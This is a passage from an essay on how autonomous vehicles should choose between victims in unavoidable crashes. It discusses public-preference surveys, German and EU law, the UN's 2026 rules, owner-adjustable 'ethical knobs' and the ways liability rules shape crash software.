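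The policymakers are supposed to look for coherence among the public's judgements and principles, not their own. It would be hard to tell whether they had done so, because officials could call a popular preference a bias or a considered judgement depending on whether they liked it. If the panel published every preference it rejected, with its reasons, other people could at least check whether it had applied the same standard to all of them.

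Savulescu and colleagues also limit how long the process goes on. Rawls' version adjusts judgements and principles repeatedly, while they aim only to find a justified policy, without resolving the dispute between theories. This is sensible for a regulator with a deadline. They want officials to collect the decisions cars make on the road and audit them against moral theories. These audits could show that a rule needs another revision.

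Gros and colleagues propose a more regular cycle, which they call the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop. It has four connected parts:

- Governance keeps the car's rules within legal and moral limits.
- Design turns public preferences into rules for behaviour.
- Development builds and checks the system.
- Operation manages the cars in use and sends what people learn from them back to the other parts.

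Next, they plan to show people simulations of an AV that uses their weights, along with the reasons for each decision. If participants consistently disagree with how the car treats responsibility or legality, the researchers would change the model, for instance by letting one attribute's weight depend on another attribute.

Their existing data show why people should see the reasons as well as the outcome. In dangerous scenarios, an action's score fell by 1.87 when it severely violated the law instead of obeying it, but by only 1.15 when the victim died instead of being severely injured. Taken literally, people cared more about whether the car obeyed the law than about whether the victim died. Yet only 13% of participants said that a car should always consider legality, and 21% said it never should. Participants also often called favouring younger people ethically problematic, but a victim's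 stage of life strongly influenced their choices.

The first version of the model had many overlapping attributes, so the weight for legality may be wrong. If participants saw a car let someone die to avoid breaking a traffic law, they could say whether they accepted it. If they did not, the researchers would still have to decide whether to trust the original choices or the later reaction. A feedback loop can keep revealing these conflicts, but resolving them requires a principle. Without one, the loop would follow public opinion, even towards a new prejudice.

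Public institutions are starting to pay for methods like these, although so far mainly in medicine. The National University of Singapore's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium and Algorithmic Bioethics in Medical Ethics* describes a project there, led by Savulescu, with two million Singapore dollars of funding from 2022 to 2026. In June 2026, Bauer (2026) advertised a job in a larger national programme, also named after collective reflective equilibrium, which covers AI as well as pandemics, precision medicine and healthy ageing. A citizens' jury on crash rules could use the same approach. It could debate a principle such as "ignore age" in an afternoon, but not 18 million comparisons. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* suggests having people choose principles instead of judging many separate cases, because principles are easier for the public to understand and evaluate.

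### What engineers would do differently

The arguments lead to different software even from the same survey results. An engineer who relies on legitimacy would install the public's average weights, after a proper vote and within limits that protect basic claims. One who relies on evidence would use the average only for preferences that look free of shared error. One who relies on reflection would treat the weights as a draft and wait for deliberation. Three of the Moral Machine's findings show where these engineers would disagree.

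| Finding | Legitimacy | Evidence | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer to save more people | Install it | Install it, since it persists across methods | Install it, with support from two of the three theories |
| People prefer to save the young | Install it if a vote on the policy confirms it | Leave it out, since the answer depends on the question | Deliberate first |
| People prefer to save women | Leave it out if it violates a basic claim | Leave it out, since most people choose equality when they can | Leave it out, since no theory supports it |

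Because the arguments agree on numbers and gender, a designer can act on those findings without first deciding which argument is best. Even then, the preference for saving more people gives only a general direction for the car's choices, because Moral Machine visitors compared only deaths that were certain to occur.

The argument from reflection is the strongest of the three because it can include what is right in the other two. It can count public support as a reason for a policy and give more weight to judgements that many people reach independently. But reflection is also the slowest method and the easiest for officials to manipulate, and it may never settle whether cars should consider age. Cars need some rule about age in the meantime. Ignoring age is a reasonable default, since a car often can't tell how old a pedestrian is and a regulator could still change the rule if deliberation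 later favoured the young.

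## What the law requires and who may set the rule

German law already forbids an AV to choose between human lives on the basis of age, so carmakers there cannot wait for further deliberation on the question. According to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Germany was the first country to pass a comprehensive law on driverless cars and hoped that others would copy it.

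### The German Ethics Commission

The law grew out of a report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car company executives. Its 20 rules are advice and do not bind anyone. Several concern unavoidable crashes:

- A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.
- Nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
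- A car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Designers must not offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The rule about offsetting victims seems to forbid weighing numbers of victims and then allow it. The Commission refuses to let a car kill one person to save several. It relies partly on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court, for similar reasons, rejected a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked planes, because this would treat innocent passengers as mere instruments. But a programmer doesn't know in advance who the victims will be. The Commission thinks a program that lowers everyone's risk equally could be justified, since it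 was in everyone's interests, including those of the people it later kills. It compares such a program to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

Equal benefit is a hard condition to meet. If cars had to kill either a lone pedestrian or a group of three in each of 1,000 crashes, choosing at random would kill about 500 lone pedestrians and 1,500 people in groups. Always sparing the group would kill 1,000 lone pedestrians, half as many people in total. This rule would halve everyone's risk if everyone walked alone equally often. But it would double the risk for a person who always walked alone, so it would not be in their interest.

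The Commission could not agree on what a car should do when it already threatens several people and can only reduce how many it hits. For example, a car sliding towards three people might be able to steer to hit only one of them. Steering would spare two people and put nobody new in danger, so it is much easier to defend than steering towards a bystander. The Commission thought it reasonable to require cars to minimise deaths in such cases, but asked for further study.

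### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany's binding rule, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, has applied since July 2021. It requires an AV to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- The system aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
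- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not give people different weights because of their personal characteristics.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that became the Act, gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, so the ban almost certainly covers social status too. The government also argued in the bill that any list of rules for particular dilemmas would have gaps, and it preferred a general framework for programmers.

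Read literally, the ban applies only when human lives are in danger, so it does not cover a choice of which of two people to hit when either would suffer a broken leg. The Commission's version covers all unavoidable accidents.

The Act also omits the Commission's ban on offsetting victims. Kirchmair points out that it does not require a car to save the greater number either. Whether a car may take the number of victims into account therefore depends on the German constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. Most German legal scholars take this to forbid sacrificing one person to save several. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the Commission's work on unavoidable harm, agrees that killing an innocent person is unlawful but argues that some wrongs are worse than others, so the law can still require cars to minimize deaths.

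Kirchmair thinks the hijacked plane is a misleading comparison because shooting it down would certainly kill the passengers, whereas a car usually chooses between probabilities of harm. This is a good reply for most crashes, but it gets weaker as the probability rises. Exposing a bystander to a 1% chance of death to save five people resembles an ordinary traffic risk, but a 95% chance is much more like shooting down the plane. The Act sets no threshold between the two.

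The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026, sets out more detailed approval rules. It requires an AV to detect people, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks to all of them and choose a suitable manoeuvre. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not give those people's protection a lower priority than its occupants'. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule", because it came after a Mercedes official's public statement on the subject.

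Multiplying the cyclist's harm by 1.5, as in the opening example, is probably lawful, because the weight depends on whom the emergency originally threatened, not on who the cyclist is. Multiplying the occupants' harm by 1.5 would break the Mercedes rule whenever lives were at stake. Giving extra weight to people outside the car seems to be allowed, although the Commission says nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others.

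Suppose an AV that cannot stop is heading for five people and could steer towards one. The approval rules do not require it to swerve, because that would endanger somebody else. A company can cite those rules if its car brakes in its lane, but has to rely on a disputed reading of the constitution if the car swerves. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend braking, even though no statute forbids the swerve.

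### Which popular preferences a car could use

Most of the Moral Machine's nine preferences would be unlawful or legally risky to build into a German car.

| Preference for sparing | Position in Germany when lives are at stake |
|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Required |
| Younger people, women or fit people | Forbidden |
| People of higher status | Almost certainly forbidden |
| More people | Unsettled |
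| People crossing legally | Not mentioned |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Probably allowed, within limits |
| Whoever is safe if the car stays on course | Not mentioned, but often the legally safer choice |

The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine's data would therefore be illegal in Germany, even if a referendum had approved it. Engineers would have to remove age, gender, fitness and profession from its features. It could still count how many people and animals each option would kill, and perhaps take into account who was crossing legally.

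A car that gave less weight to people crossing illegally would put young children and people with dementia at greater risk, because they are more likely to step into the road at the wrong time. This would indirectly bring age and mental constitution back into the decision, even though crossing illegally is arguably an action rather than a personal characteristic.

Estimates of harm create a similar problem. An older pedestrian is more likely to die than a younger one at the same impact speed. A planner that used this fact would protect older people more, even if nobody had given age a moral weight. German law requires the car to weigh risks but forbids weighting by physical constitution, and it does not define the boundary between the two. The Munich planner avoids the question by using average harm for each type of road user.

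### Rules outside Germany

In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission declined to prescribe solutions to dilemmas. According to Kirchmair, the group thought a car might struggle to switch from ordinary risk reduction to a special program for dilemmas, and it wanted the public to help decide such cases. The Munich planner is partly an attempt to turn the group's advice into software.

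The European Union's binding rules are closer to Germany's. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what a fully automated vehicle needs for type approval, the official permission to sell a model. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the vehicle may not weight people by personal characteristics. It also may not put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. Like the German Act, the regulation has no rule on whether a car may save five people by endangering one.

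The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical rules to two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month after adoption.

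These rules require an AV to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must show this mainly through a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument backed by evidence. Pass-or-fail tests play a smaller part. Neither the competent-driver standard nor the unreasonable-risk standard gives much help in a dilemma. Competent drivers have no agreed way to choose between victims, and an official who judged whether a weight of 1.5 created an "unreasonable" risk would be making a moral decision.

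However, GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the drafters discussed a May proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no rule on whom a car should protect in an unavoidable crash. Ministers could use the principles to adopt a rule like Germany's without a new Act.

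In 2011, Nevada passed the first US law generally allowing driverless cars, but no federal statute specifies how a car must choose between victims. The federal regulator oversees vehicle safety and collects crash reports, while the states control traffic law and most compensation law. In its 2016 guidance, the federal government asked companies to consider ethical conflicts, but it dropped this request from the 2017 version. American companies therefore have more freedom than German ones to decide how their cars weigh potential victims against each other, although a jury may later find their design unreasonable.

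China is preparing mandatory national standards for automated driving, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements, as well as training and information for users. The ministry's announcement did not mention unavoidable crashes.

### Duties that drivers already owe

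Gerdes and colleagues think that existing law settles most dilemmas. Every driver owes other road users a duty of care, and traffic law spells out much of what this involves, such as giving way at crossings and checking that a lane is clear before moving into it. They think an AV should meet the same duties. If someone else creates an emergency by breaking a duty, the AV should do everything it can to avoid hitting that person without breaking its duty to a third person.

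In the opening example, the AV should therefore brake in its lane, because the cyclist is riding lawfully and is entitled to expect that the AV will not swerve into them. The AV doesn't need to compare the expected harms. If the cyclist were not there, the AV could cross a lane marking to avoid the pedestrian. Germany's approval rules lead to the same result, because they require a swerve only if it endangers nobody.

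This approach has the advantage of using rules that road users already know, and it doesn't require a car to estimate anyone's age or social value. It also fits the crash record, in which another road user usually hits the AV.

Legal duties are less useful when every manoeuvre breaches one. Suppose an AV misjudges a wet road and reaches a crossing too fast to stop. Two people are crossing legally in front of it, a cyclist is in the lane to its left and a pedestrian is on the pavement to its right. The AV owes all four a duty not to hit them, and none of them has done anything wrong. The duties make clear that the company is to blame, but not which way the car should steer.

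A defender could say the car should stay in its lane to avoid endangering anyone new. That may be right, but it relies on a moral distinction between leaving a danger where it is and redirecting it. The defender could also say that the decisive breach came earlier, when the car drove too fast. This is a good reason to expect such cases to be rare, and Gerdes and colleagues only need to claim that duties settle most cases.

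Small risks are a more serious difficulty because they are common. Suppose the AV could save the pedestrian's life by moving slightly left, but with a 1% chance of knocking the cyclist over. If any added risk to the cyclist breaches a duty, the car must hit the pedestrian, which seems too strict. If the duty is only to take reasonable care, a 1% risk might be acceptable but not a 40% risk. Somebody then has to decide how much risk reasonable care allows, which is much the same problem as choosing a weight.

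### The owner, the manufacturer or the state

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed in 2017 that each AV should have an "ethical knob". The user could set it anywhere between fully altruistic, which puts other people first, and fully egoistic, which puts the occupants first. At the middle setting, the car would give everyone's life equal weight.

One simple version gives the occupants' risk a weight of w and other people's risk a weight of 1 − w. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist on a road with a barrier, a close pass puts a risk of 0.016 on the cyclist and 0.001 on the occupant. Moving towards the barrier changes these to 0.004 and 0.008. The two options tie when

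0.001w + 0.016(1 − w) = 0.008w + 0.004(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.63. An owner who turned the knob higher than this, counting their own life as more than about 1.7 times as important as the cyclist's, would make the car pass close to the cyclist.

The case for the knob is partly legal. Courts may excuse a driver who harms somebody to save their own life in an emergency, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger. The knob returns the choice, and some responsibility for it, to a person whose life is at stake. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving has a related concern about freedom. A programmer who decides that a car should drive off a cliff to save some children makes a life-or-death decision for the person inside. The Commission warns that the state could become very paternalistic by prescribing the correct choice.

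But the cyclist's life is also at stake, and the cyclist has no control over the knob. In Germany and under the EU rules, the egoistic settings would be illegal when lives are in danger. A knob limited to settings between impartial and altruistic would be easier to defend, because an owner who turned it towards altruism would mostly be accepting risk for themselves. An altruistic setting could still endanger passengers who had not agreed to it, such as the owner's children.

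Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that owners would be better off if the state imposed one setting on everyone. They describe the choice of setting as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off when all of them do. Suppose two owners each face a risk of 2 deaths per million trips when both cars are impartial. Switching one car to the egoistic setting lowers its owner's risk by 1 and raises the other owner's by 2, so if both switch, each faces a risk of 3.

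| Settings | Your risk | The other owner's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both impartial | 2 | 2 |
| Only yours egoistic | 1 | 4 |
| Only the other's egoistic | 4 | 1 |
| Both egoistic | 3 | 3 |

You are safer with an egoistic car whatever the other owner chooses. But if you both choose one, you each face a risk of 3, instead of the 2 you would each face with impartial cars. A mandatory impartial setting makes you both safer without requiring you to trust each other.

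The argument depends on egoism raising other people's risk by more than it lowers the owner's. If the switch lowered your risk by 2 and raised the other owner's by only 1, both of you would be safer in egoistic cars. The argument also depends on owners behaving selfishly, which the surveys of car buyers make plausible. It leaves out pedestrians, who have no setting to give up in exchange for other people's restraint. Their strong claim to protection rests on fairness, not on a bargain between owners.

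If neither the owner nor the state chooses the rule, the manufacturer does. Its engineers know what the sensors can detect and can correct a bad rule quickly. But manufacturers compete for customers who want their cars to protect them, and they have no mandate from other road users. Kirchmair argues that the law, not private companies, should govern life-and-death decisions. Software also needs more precise instructions than "reduce harm", so Kirchmair wants the law to include numbers.

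In practice, the German state forbids some weights, manufacturers choose the rest, and owners have no legal right to set them. This is a sensible way to protect basic claims, but it leaves companies to decide how much extra risk a bystander may bear for the sake of others.

### What liability rewards

The rules on compensation also influence these choices, because a company can reduce its costs by changing whom its cars hit. Under German traffic law, a vehicle's keeper generally has to compensate people the vehicle injures even if nobody was at fault, and insurance covers the cost. Victims may receive less if they helped cause the crash. A manufacturer can also be liable if the product was defective.

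The opening example shows how much the compensation rule can matter. Suppose compensation is proportional to expected harm.

| Harm that leads to compensation | Brake in lane | Brake and steer left |
|---|---|---|
| All harm | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| All harm, but only half of the pedestrian's | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Only harm to the cyclist | 0 | 0.24 |

A company that wanted only to minimise these payments would steer towards the cyclist under the first rule and brake under the other two. Halving the pedestrian's compensation has the same effect as halving the pedestrian's weight in the cost function. A legislature that changed the compensation rules could therefore change how cars behave in crashes, perhaps without intending to.

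A manufacturer could also be liable for harm caused by a system that saves lives overall. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compares crash software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. This rule protects useful inventions but leaves a court to decide what was reasonable.

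Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?* describes a 2012 incident near Aschaffenburg in which a driver had a stroke, lost consciousness and pulled the steering wheel to the right. The car would probably have stopped in some bushes, but its lane-keeping assistant steered it back onto the road, and it continued into the town at high speed. The assistant worked as its designers intended. A court applying the airbag principle would have to ask whether the designers should have foreseen an unconscious driver and made the car stop. The Commission also says that manufacturers must keep monitoring and improving systems they have already sold, so a manufacturer excused for not foreseeing the first such crash might not be excused for a later one.

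Liability can also discourage openness. A document that sets the cyclist's weight at 1.5 shows that the company thought about the cyclist, but an injured pedestrian's lawyer could use it to argue that the company chose to value their client less. A company might therefore prefer to leave the trade-off inside a learned model, where nobody has written down a number. After a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

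Several laws are meant to counter this incentive. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information about an AV or to give false information. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective if they refuse. German manufacturers must give the regulator access to their software and algorithms on request, and the regulator must withdraw approval if a car no longer meets section 1e. Beyond this, the Commission wanted public guidance on how companies program their cars and an independent body to review it. Giving access only to the regulator would not tell cyclists how much weight the cars around them are programmed to give to their lives.
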